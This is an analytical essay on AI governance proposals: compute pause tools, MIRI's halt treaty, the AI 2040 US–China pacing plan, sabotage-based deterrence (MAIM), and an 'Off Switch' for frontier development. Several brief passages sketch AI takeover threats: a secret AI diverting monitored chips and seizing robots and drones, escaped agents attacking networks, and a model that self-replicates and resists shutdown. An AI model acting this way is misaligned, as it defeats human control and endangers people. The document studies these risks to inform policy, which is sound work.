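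The second design is the "Compute Pause Button", which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues describe in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025). It is a set of tools for stopping training runs above a threshold, whatever agreement governments reach. The tools include a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, production quotas and limits built into the hardware.

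Of these, *offline licensing* comes closest to an off switch. Each chip would be licensed for a certain number of operations, and would stop or slow down sharply after using them up. The owner would then need a new license, which the authorities could refuse. This would lengthen breakout time even for a government that seized its own data centers, because the chips would soon stop working. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version based on firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but a skilled attacker might disable it or forge licenses. Tamper-resistant hardware would need several years of research.

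Another option is to limit how fast chips can communicate, since large training runs move a lot of data between them. Such a limit could be ready in under a year, but may not work for long. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that training can be spread across sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need. Developers might also evade a cap on each chip by splitting one large run into many small ones.

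The Pause Button leaves out the most controversial part of MIRI's plan, a ban on AI research. Regulators would instead lower the compute threshold as methods improved, using tests of how much compute a given level of performance required. However, each reduction would bring more developers and smaller clusters under regulation.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A long halt would give up whatever better AI could have done for medicine, science and living standards. MIRI replies that existing models would remain available and work on specialized systems could continue. That would preserve some of the benefits, but not those of more capable general-purpose AI. If such systems would have cured serious diseases, many people would die because of a twenty-year halt. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt has drawbacks but think the risk of extinction outweighs them. Someone who puts that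 risk at 1%, or doubts that a halt would reduce it much, could reasonably disagree.

The size of the loss depends on when the halt ends. MIRI's treaty has no expiry date. Possible conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift it, so either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely resume.

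Critics also worry that a halt would help authoritarian governments. The draft would concentrate AI chips in known places, monitor researchers' employment and give two governments, one of them already authoritarian, a veto over the technology. Scher and colleagues respond that racing ahead is more dangerous, because between one and ten people could end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight as protection against abuse. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon under a single company's control, but less so if ordinary regulation could prevent that. A monitoring system built for an emergency might also be hard to dismantle afterwards.

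### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

According to the *overhang* argument, companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep having ideas during a halt, then use all of them at once when it ended. At its recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI compute would be 36 times larger after three years. If methods also improved threefold each year, the same capability would then need one twenty-seventh of the compute. Together, these changes would allow a training run equivalent to one nearly 1,000 times larger than was possible when the halt began. AI might then pass in months through stages that would otherwise have taken years, leaving less time to notice problems in intermediate systems.

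Even so, a jump would not necessarily cancel the delay. Developers would at most catch up to where they would have been without a halt, and would probably fall short, because they would have missed three years of experience with larger models. Whether the halt is worthwhile depends on whether the safety work done in the meantime is worth more than a gradual approach.

In Gan's model of two countries developing AI, compute keeps growing during a pause and development resumes faster afterwards. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and 27% if both first pause for a year and continue safety research. But much of this benefit comes from the model's assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. The results also depend on what happens after one country reaches the most advanced AI in the model. With a two-year pause, the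 chance of catastrophe is 7% if reaching that point ends the danger from both countries, and 79% if the other country continues developing its own, less safe version.

A treaty can reduce the overhang by limiting what accumulates, as MIRI's draft does with its production cap and research ban. Governments could also raise the compute limit gradually, as Finke suggests, instead of removing it on a fixed date. He warns that developers who expected a treaty to lapse could spend its last months preparing to scale up. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause that stops only large training runs than against MIRI's full plan. But the measures that reduce the overhang are among the most costly and intrusive parts of that plan, and keeping them in place for decades would take a great deal of political support.

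## A US–China agreement to continue at a controlled pace

Under a treaty halt, the world would go without better general-purpose AI for decades. Some people who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence think the United States and China could instead keep building AI at a pace that both governments accept and each can verify. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

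Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains its one artificial rule in *Introducing Plan A*, his summary on Astral Codex Ten. The American government makes only good decisions, while every other government behaves as it naturally would and cheats when that benefits it. The scenario can therefore help to show whether a deal would hold if the American government wanted one, but not how the government would actually decide.

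### From chip factories to a shared ceiling

In the scenario, several frightening AI models appear in the late 2020s, and the US government concludes that it cannot control events while everyone is racing. It fears that China would overtake the US if America slowed alone, so the president proposes joint regulation. China's leaders accept because they have similar worries and because, being behind, they would rather have an enforced tie than lose.

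The US and China don't trust each other, so the agreement starts with controls on hardware. Both governments order the few firms that design and make AI chips to ship new ones only to licensed buyers, and both send auditors to check that they comply.

The two countries then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, but that may be hard to achieve in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about a third of all Chinese AI compute, and sales records would help little in finding those chips. Many are probably in large sites that satellites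 can see, though, and Beijing could declare them if it meant to comply. Whether inspectors could reach 98.5% therefore depends mostly on how well they can detect chips that a government decides to hide.

The chips would go to monitored data centers, where the other country's auditors could inspect them. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox) estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Each government would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other government could see what it allowed.

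Once the two governments can see each other's chips, they set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and raise it together at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba keep training and selling models below the ceiling, and people everywhere can use them. Other countries join in return for data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most talented humans. The AI Futures Project thinks people could control systems of that ability even if the systems' goals were somewhat wrong, but it does not think the same of superintelligence. These human-level systems then do most of the research on how to make more powerful ones safe. Around 2040, when researchers are very confident of the results, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons,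 and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

If the scenario's economics are right, the world would give up much less under this agreement than under a halt, because the economy Rodriguez and Cox describe still roughly doubles every year.

Companies would also have to publish their research methods, though not the models themselves. The AI Futures Project wants progress to come mainly from adding chips, because governments can destroy chips if the deal fails but cannot take back an algorithm. Publication is meant to slow algorithmic progress, since a company that must share its discoveries with competitors has less reason to fund them. Critics answer that researchers like to publish and that companies would still benefit from being first. According to the project's online discussion of the plan, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that transparency alone would not slow algorithmic progress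 enough and that regulation would be essential.

### Why the plan has a time limit

The danger of AI is a reason for the two countries to go slowly, but a slower pace requires their agreement to last longer, and agreements between rivals break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it in 2023. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran within three years. If a pacing deal collapsed before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely, the race would resume with more chips and better methods.

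A secret project would also be limited to the chips that inspectors never found. In the branch of the scenario that includes such a project, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The AI Futures Project calculates that with so little compute, the secret project would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage.

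A single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 500,000 H100s only about two months. The decade is mostly for research, and the estimate assumes that research is slow without a very large number of chips. If small experiments turned out to be enough, or if the open projects published the missing ideas, the secret project would need less time.

Ordinary progress in chips and algorithms would end the arrangement anyway once a university's computers could train a dangerous model. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, adds that delay is also dangerous, because advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

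### Putting chips within the rival's reach

Inspectors can report that a country has broken the deal, but they cannot stop a government that expels them and keeps the chips. Plan A therefore aims to have chips built under the deal disabled or destroyed if it collapses. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips. Each could also build its new data centers near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Plan A relies on these measures, whereas Scher and colleagues suggest similar ones as optional safeguards for their halt treaty.

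The paper calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*, after the nuclear doctrine. A government that left the deal to train a forbidden model would lose the chips it needed to do so. It could destroy its rival's new chips in return, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before.

Without this threat, Plan A could leave the world in more danger than before, because it lets so many chips accumulate. The stock of 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029 is about twelve times the stock at the end of 2025, and the plan's rules allow up to 100 billion later. One percent of that later stock could in principle complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 42 minutes. The ceiling limits what owners do with their chips, and if the agreement collapsed while the chips survived, nothing would limit how owners used them.

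A sudden advance in algorithms would be dangerous even while the deal held. Because the plan discourages research on algorithms, large and easy improvements might remain undiscovered, and whoever found one would have a vast number of chips to use it on. One critic in the discussion imagines a secret project that builds the smartest AI in the world. The AI finds a way to move a few percent of the monitored chips out of the rival's reach, then takes over the robots and drones that the booming economy has produced.

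The threat to destroy chips may also become less believable as the stock of them grows. By the late 2030s much of each country's economy would depend on these chips, and a leader would hesitate to lose them over a suspicious experiment.

If compute control failed, almost none of Plan A would still work. Inspectors could not enforce the ceiling, and neither country could hold the other's chips at risk. Companies might continue publishing their research, but that would help secret projects as much as anyone else.

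### Stopping for longer, or making fewer chips

The AI Futures Project describes a much longer stop, *Plan S*, as a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Supporters of Plan S hope to gain more than 25 years. In one version, China, the United States and its allies would destroy many of their AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and their equipment. The critic who proposed this estimates that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again, so a broken agreement would not immediately restart the race.

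The AI Futures Project worries more about hidden chips in this case. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage because everyone else would have far more. Without an AI chip industry, the same project might be the only one anywhere near superintelligence. The critic replies that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, that spies would probably find the project, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would also be willing to bomb a secret project. These are good answers if the project needs 100,000 working chips, but they are weaker if better algorithms reduce that number to a few thousand.

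The two sides also disagree about what the time is for. Plan A would use it to have very capable AI do safety research. The critic hopes that after a century without the race, the great powers would be as friendly as France and Germany are today and could restart AI development slowly. That is a lot to hope for, but so is Plan A's assumption that AI systems of uncertain loyalty would do honest research on their successors.

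An employee of Lightcone, an organization that worked on the scenario, suggests a compromise in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms advance. With fewer chips in existence, a collapse of the agreement would be less dangerous, and regulators would not have to judge research. The employee thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

More chips and better methods have each recently brought roughly a threefold gain a year. If the stock of chips stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, reaching a given capability would take roughly twice as long. If superintelligence were four years away, that would delay it by only about four years. For a 15-year delay, the chip shortage would also have to slow research on algorithms a great deal. It might, since many ideas need large experiments, and this version depends most on the assumption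 that it would.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, points out that Plan A has elaborate rules for locating and destroying chips but no international procedure for deciding what the chips may do. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is fine and American ones want it banned, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The reviewer argues that nations sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way, and that they would be especially reluctant to do so when failure could mean destroying a large part of both economies.

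One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The author argued that even without one, transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on today's race. That may be true once a deal is running, but it does not explain why a cautious government would sign. The lack of a better procedure also affects the timetable, because if the two countries cannot agree to raise the ceiling, it presumably stays where it is while hidden projects continue and the agreement ages.

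A formal procedure would not solve the whole problem, because measurement cannot settle some of the necessary judgments. Monitoring equipment might show that a data center trained a certain model with a certain method, but not whether the method was safe. The reviewer contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other can see it. With AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might then hesitate during a real emergency, or destroy its rival's chips for some unrelated reason and claim it acted for safety.

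Smaller violations would be even harder to judge. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics sense that the model has also become smarter, but the usual tests do not show it. By the time the understaffed American regulator raises the issue, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The critic doubts that this kind of supervision could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

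It is also unclear whether either government would accept the deal. The reviewer puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident and rising China might not believe that a gap of a few months could be fatal, and so might see no need for such an invasive deal. The author concedes that this would significantly weaken the argument for Chinese participation, but adds that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Whichever country is ahead has more to lose by accepting parity. Agreement may therefore be most likely when neither government is confident of winning, or when both fear AI more than they fear each other.

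Other countries would also have to accept the plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put data centers, although both have governments with their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential parts of the chip supply chain and would demand something in return for cooperating. Their demands need not prevent an agreement, but they would make the negotiation slower and much more complicated than a deal between two presidents.

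Citizens might also object, because the monitoring would make it technically easy for governments to read what people ask AI systems. The plan reserves some capacity for services that keep no record of their users' requests, but fully guarantees this privacy on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The author says Plan A would still work with a much larger private share.

### Using a threat to get a deal

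In Plan A, China agrees largely because it is losing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the same incentive but do not expect it to be enough, because they argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries, an exchange they sum up as "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

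The United States could most obviously restrict AI chips and the equipment for making them. China would have more reason to accept a deal if the threat of restrictions were credible and the offer were fair. Amodei wants to withhold chips whether or not there is a deal, to preserve the American lead, and China would then gain little by slowing down. The United States can bargain with a restriction only if it is willing to relax it, so the same controls cannot fully serve both Amodei's strategy and a negotiated slowdown.

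American policy may not be steady enough for such a threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between trading away technology controls and enforcing them rigorously, and predicts something in between. Washington would have less to offer in exchange for pacing if it had already relaxed the controls for ordinary commercial concessions, and Beijing would have less to fear if the controls were poorly enforced.

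China can also retaliate. *Elemental Leverage* (Richards and Hanacek) notes that China's chief trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, warned in August 2025 that China would answer tighter technology controls by restricting exports of the metals that advanced technology needs. These include the rare earths used in jet engines, electric cars and precision weapons. A threat meant to open negotiations on AI could therefore easily lead to a trade war.

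Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would keep talks about AI risk separate from the economic contest. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country, and a threat of throttling would seem to confirm it. But Thorbecke only wants each government to understand what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Friendly talks may be the better way to get that information, but they are less likely to persuade either government to give up an advantage, which a pacing deal requires.

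### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two countries said they would resume official talks on AI safety, which had been stalled for two years. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to raise pacing at the September meeting. It argued that important groups might ignore the idea until at least one of the two governments treated it as a possibility. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

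Xi's state visit to Washington on September 24 had a narrow outcome. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a direct line for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the direct line, or what each side would have to tell the other.

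The announced terms on AI include no limit on training, no count of chips and no inspections. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Plan A would leave regulation to each country, but it would also put Chinese auditors in American data centers, and it is hard to imagine the White House accepting that under its current policy.

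A direct line could be useful even without control of compute. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. The next exchange was due by November, and McFaul (2026) mentions in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that Trump was on his way to China on November 18. By early December, neither government had announced an agreement to control the pace of AI development.

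## Deterring rivals by the threat of sabotage

Trump and Xi agreed to no limits on AI, but deterrence is meant to work even between governments that cannot agree. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed deterrence by sabotage in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build AI strong enough to dominate it permanently. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build such AI. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM.

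The activity they most want to deter is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that a small lead could grow very quickly once machines did the research, and that the developer could also lose control of the result. Either outcome would threaten other countries, however peaceful the developer's intentions. A rival would respond in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical strikes. The early steps would serve partly as warnings, giving the other side a chance to back down.

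The name echoes *mutual assured destruction*, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a government threatens to act before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. But a government has to judge how dangerous an unfinished project is, which is also a difficulty for Plan A. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM makes striking first the policy, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by doing so.

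### What deterrence needs from compute

Frontier AI is easy to threaten because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few places. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centers are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Rivals can also see them, since even an outside group like Epoch AI can track many of the largest sites. MAIM therefore requires only that advanced AI keep depending on large concentrations of chips, and no government has to control another's. To preserve this condition, its proponents want states to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to avoid fortifying them.

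Deterrence works poorly against terrorists, who may have no data centers or territory to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore combine it with *nonproliferation*, which would keep dangerous AI out of such groups' hands. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium, and propose several measures:

- Chip sellers would need a license that names the buyer, and owners would report any resale or move.
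- Inspectors would make surprise visits to compare the chips on site with the records, and tamper-evident cameras would watch between visits.
- Owners would have to prove that they had disposed of obsolete chips, so that nobody could quietly resell them.
- Firmware would let a chip confirm its location, stop working if someone moved it without permission, and connect only to approved chips.

Current tracking falls far short of this, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. A terrorist group would have much more trouble than a large Chinese company in buying, housing and powering enough chips to train a frontier model. But it would need only a few machines to run a finished model, and chip tracking would probably miss those. So the strategy also calls for protecting model files from theft and building safeguards against misuse into AI services. None of these measures would help much if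 a developer published a dangerous model for anyone to download.

### Why the threat could undermine itself

A government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide, scatter or fortify its data centers, all of which make deterrence harder. Recent wars offer some grounds for expecting it. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations) reports that Ukrainian drones disabled three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

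Russia reacted within weeks, though only with plans. By early November it was looking at ways to camouflage its data centers (Cawley, 2026, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*). A state telecommunications company had also raised the idea of moving some of them underground in talks with a mining company (Slashdot, 2026, *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers*). A data center for ordinary cloud services is probably much easier to bury than one for frontier AI.

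Burying a data center makes it harder to damage, though its power supply and waste heat might still reveal its location. Scattering the chips is worse for deterrence because it leaves rivals without an obvious place to watch or attack, and methods for training across distant sites have already improved. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such protection takes time and money, which would slow a project even if nobody attacked it. That is probably true for now, but the delay and expense may seem small to a government that believes it is competing for permanent dominance.

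Wildeford and Delaney raise the problem of hidden and distributed computing in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article conceded that a state could subvert deterrence by dispersing or hardening its compute, or by concealing its progress. The commenter suggested that rivals could threaten any large underground data center, or that states could agree to keep their compute centralized. If rivals threatened every such site, building one could lead to war. An agreement would be safer, but it would require much of the trust and inspection that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM need verification, and hope mutual threats will push states toward it.

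The strategy also conflicts with good security. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might want AI companies to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could see their work and interfere. Those who want to hold a lead need to keep those governments out. In principle a company could keep out criminals while remaining vulnerable to the best intelligence agencies, but few companies or governments would choose that.

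Some RAND researchers would abandon mutual vulnerability. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States also hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry and do not try to slow progress. This approach might well make war less likely, but it gives up the slowdown that makes MAIM attractive to people who fear losing control of AI. Mazarr is less worried about a sudden leap because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others.

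### Could a rival see a recursion begin?

To deter a recursion, a government must be able to detect it in time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds this part the weakest. Satellites can show a data center's size, but not whether its chips are serving customers or running thousands of AI researchers. Internet traffic might offer a clue, though a foreign government would usually have less access to it than the site's operator.

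Progress in algorithms is even harder to see. Researchers have developed many important methods with only a few chips, so counting data centers can miss a breakthrough. Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), citing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised senior American officials in January 2025. American analysts could also misread a Chinese stockpile of chips for a national cloud service as a sign that China was about to overtake the United States, and recommend an attack.

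Spies inside the companies could fill some of these gaps. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI developers as "remarkably lax", so well-resourced governments can probably learn a great deal. Deterrence then depends on poor security at these companies at least as much as on visible buildings, and it will weaken as that security improves. Arnold adds that watching a project and stealing its secrets can look much the same, so the spying might itself raise tensions.

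Even good intelligence may not show that anyone has crossed a red line. Wildeford and Delaney point to "salami slicing", in which a country advances by steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI notes that a model with better programming skills is usually better at AI research too, so a developer can approach a recursion without starting a separate project for it. AI systems already do a growing share of the research, and a company could automate much more of it without crossing a red line at *fully* autonomous research if it kept a few people nominally in charge.

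Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. This is a reasonable argument for being vague about how a country would respond, but it helps less with the problem of detection. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could be well under way before another government was sure of it.

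MIRI also finds the plan circular, because a government is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage, talks and mild sabotage to clarify the limits over time. That could work if AI advances slowly enough for each side to learn from the other's reactions.

They say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to step in. MIRI considers this timeline too uncertain to rely on, and thinks waiting for automated research to begin leaves almost no margin for error. Delaney observes that deterrence works best when AI progresses at an intermediate speed. If progress is too fast, China may notice too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China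 to risk an attack.

Poor information could also push governments to strike early. Each might attack because it expected the other to do so, which Mazarr and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja object that this danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that the race creates the fear, but a policy of preventive sabotage would also lead both countries to prepare attacks, and those preparations could cause fear too.

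### Enough damage without a war

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not stop them, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model or shift work to other chips. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a developer lost 11% of its chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days, and if it lost 90%, the run would take 1,000 days. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analysis draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

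Such a delay may be too small to deter a government that hopes for permanent dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to end a project, since it raises costs and could steer developers away from the riskiest methods. A delay on both sides would also give safety researchers more time, but the companies might spend much of that time repairing the damage and guarding against the next attack.

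More destructive attacks would raise the risk of war. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one project would require hitting fewer targets, at least until its developer moved the work elsewhere. The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

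The rival can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. The strikes on data centers in Russia and Ukraine are weak evidence about this choice, because those countries were already at war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

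Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give the whole sequence about a 25% chance. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Not every such case would end in a major war, but the risk is large compared with the chance of success.

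MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Other countries could see these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But they would be threatening ordinary commercial projects on much less evidence of danger, and the world would lose some benefits of AI. In practice, sabotage would become a way to enforce a halt.

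If chip registries and licenses failed, states could still threaten one another's largest data centers, though they would lose much of their protection against terrorists. Deterrence would weaken more if small, scattered clusters became enough to build superintelligence. A government might then have no limited target to attack, and could only threaten to punish the rival's whole country.

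## Building the means to stop now and deciding later

Halts, pacing deals and threats of sabotage all require governments to act on dangers that many officials do not yet take seriously. Some authors therefore ask governments only to build the capacity to slow or stop AI development, and to decide later whether to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this capacity an *Off Switch*, meaning the technology, laws and institutions for halting dangerous AI work worldwide on demand. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, would like a halt that might last decades, but they ask for the switch first because they see too little political will for the halt itself.

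People outside MIRI took up the idea in 2026. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the employees' letter in July took a similar position. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

### What makes the option valuable

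Someone who thinks a halt will probably never be necessary can still want to be able to impose one. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that governments will one day want to stop frontier training, and that preparing now raises their chance of succeeding from 10% to 40%. Preparation would then turn failure into success in 6% of possible futures. I made up these numbers, so 6% is not an estimate, but if the danger is extinction, even a few percent would justify a large expense. The argument fails if preparation barely improves the odds, or if it does enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

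Governments also do not need to agree in advance on how they would use this capacity. A government has to know what large clusters are training whether it wants developers to use certain safety methods or to stop altogether. Peter Barnett makes this point in *The Closing Window* and concludes that steering, slowing and halting AI require largely the same equipment and inspectors. He makes an exception for governments that would accept much weaker assurance, for instance by relying on lawsuits or on companies' own safety reports.

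The overlap is smaller between rival countries, where building the means to halt would leave a large part of the work of a controlled slowdown undone. Under a halt, inspectors only have to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model. If countries want development to continue in approved steps, somebody has to judge whether each step is safe, and Carlsmith points out that the evidence may include a developer's most valuable methods. American officials would expect any international body with Chinese staff to leak those methods.

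### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett counts the option as preserved if major governments that came to see further frontier development as unacceptably risky could still impose sufficient restrictions. He has in mind a regime like MIRI's draft treaty. He then lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime much costlier or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

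| What fails | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new approaches, including gains from running models for longer | Training across scattered sites; failure of research restrictions | |
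| Keeping dangerous models from existing | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate on its own | | |
| Political support | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; lack of credible enforcement |

The number of chips that inspectors miss matters more than the share, because inspectors might find nearly all the world's chips and still miss enough for one dangerous training run. A government that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. New production is easier to track than chips already sold.

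Any training threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, and controlling compute would be of little use if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Political support could also weaken as businesses and armies come to depend on AI and investors bet on further progress. A war between the United States and China would probably end any chance of negotiating inspections.

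These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and "reversible" seems generous for the influence of such fast-growing companies. The links between the pathways are more informative. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen pathways can lead directly to somebody developing a catastrophically dangerous model. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind a year later, but that would be too late if a developer had already trained such a model.

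### Why a finished model is so much harder to control

Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build a model that would, and models that someone could modify to do either. A system would therefore qualify just by being very good at AI research.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Once the model exists, regulators would have to watch clusters thousands of times smaller than the one used to train it.

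Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how a developer could prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, an insider might recover the model by measuring physical signals from the hardware.

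Once a model is publicly released, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. The worst case would be a model that could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND study that considered responses as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and he doubts even these would be certain to work.

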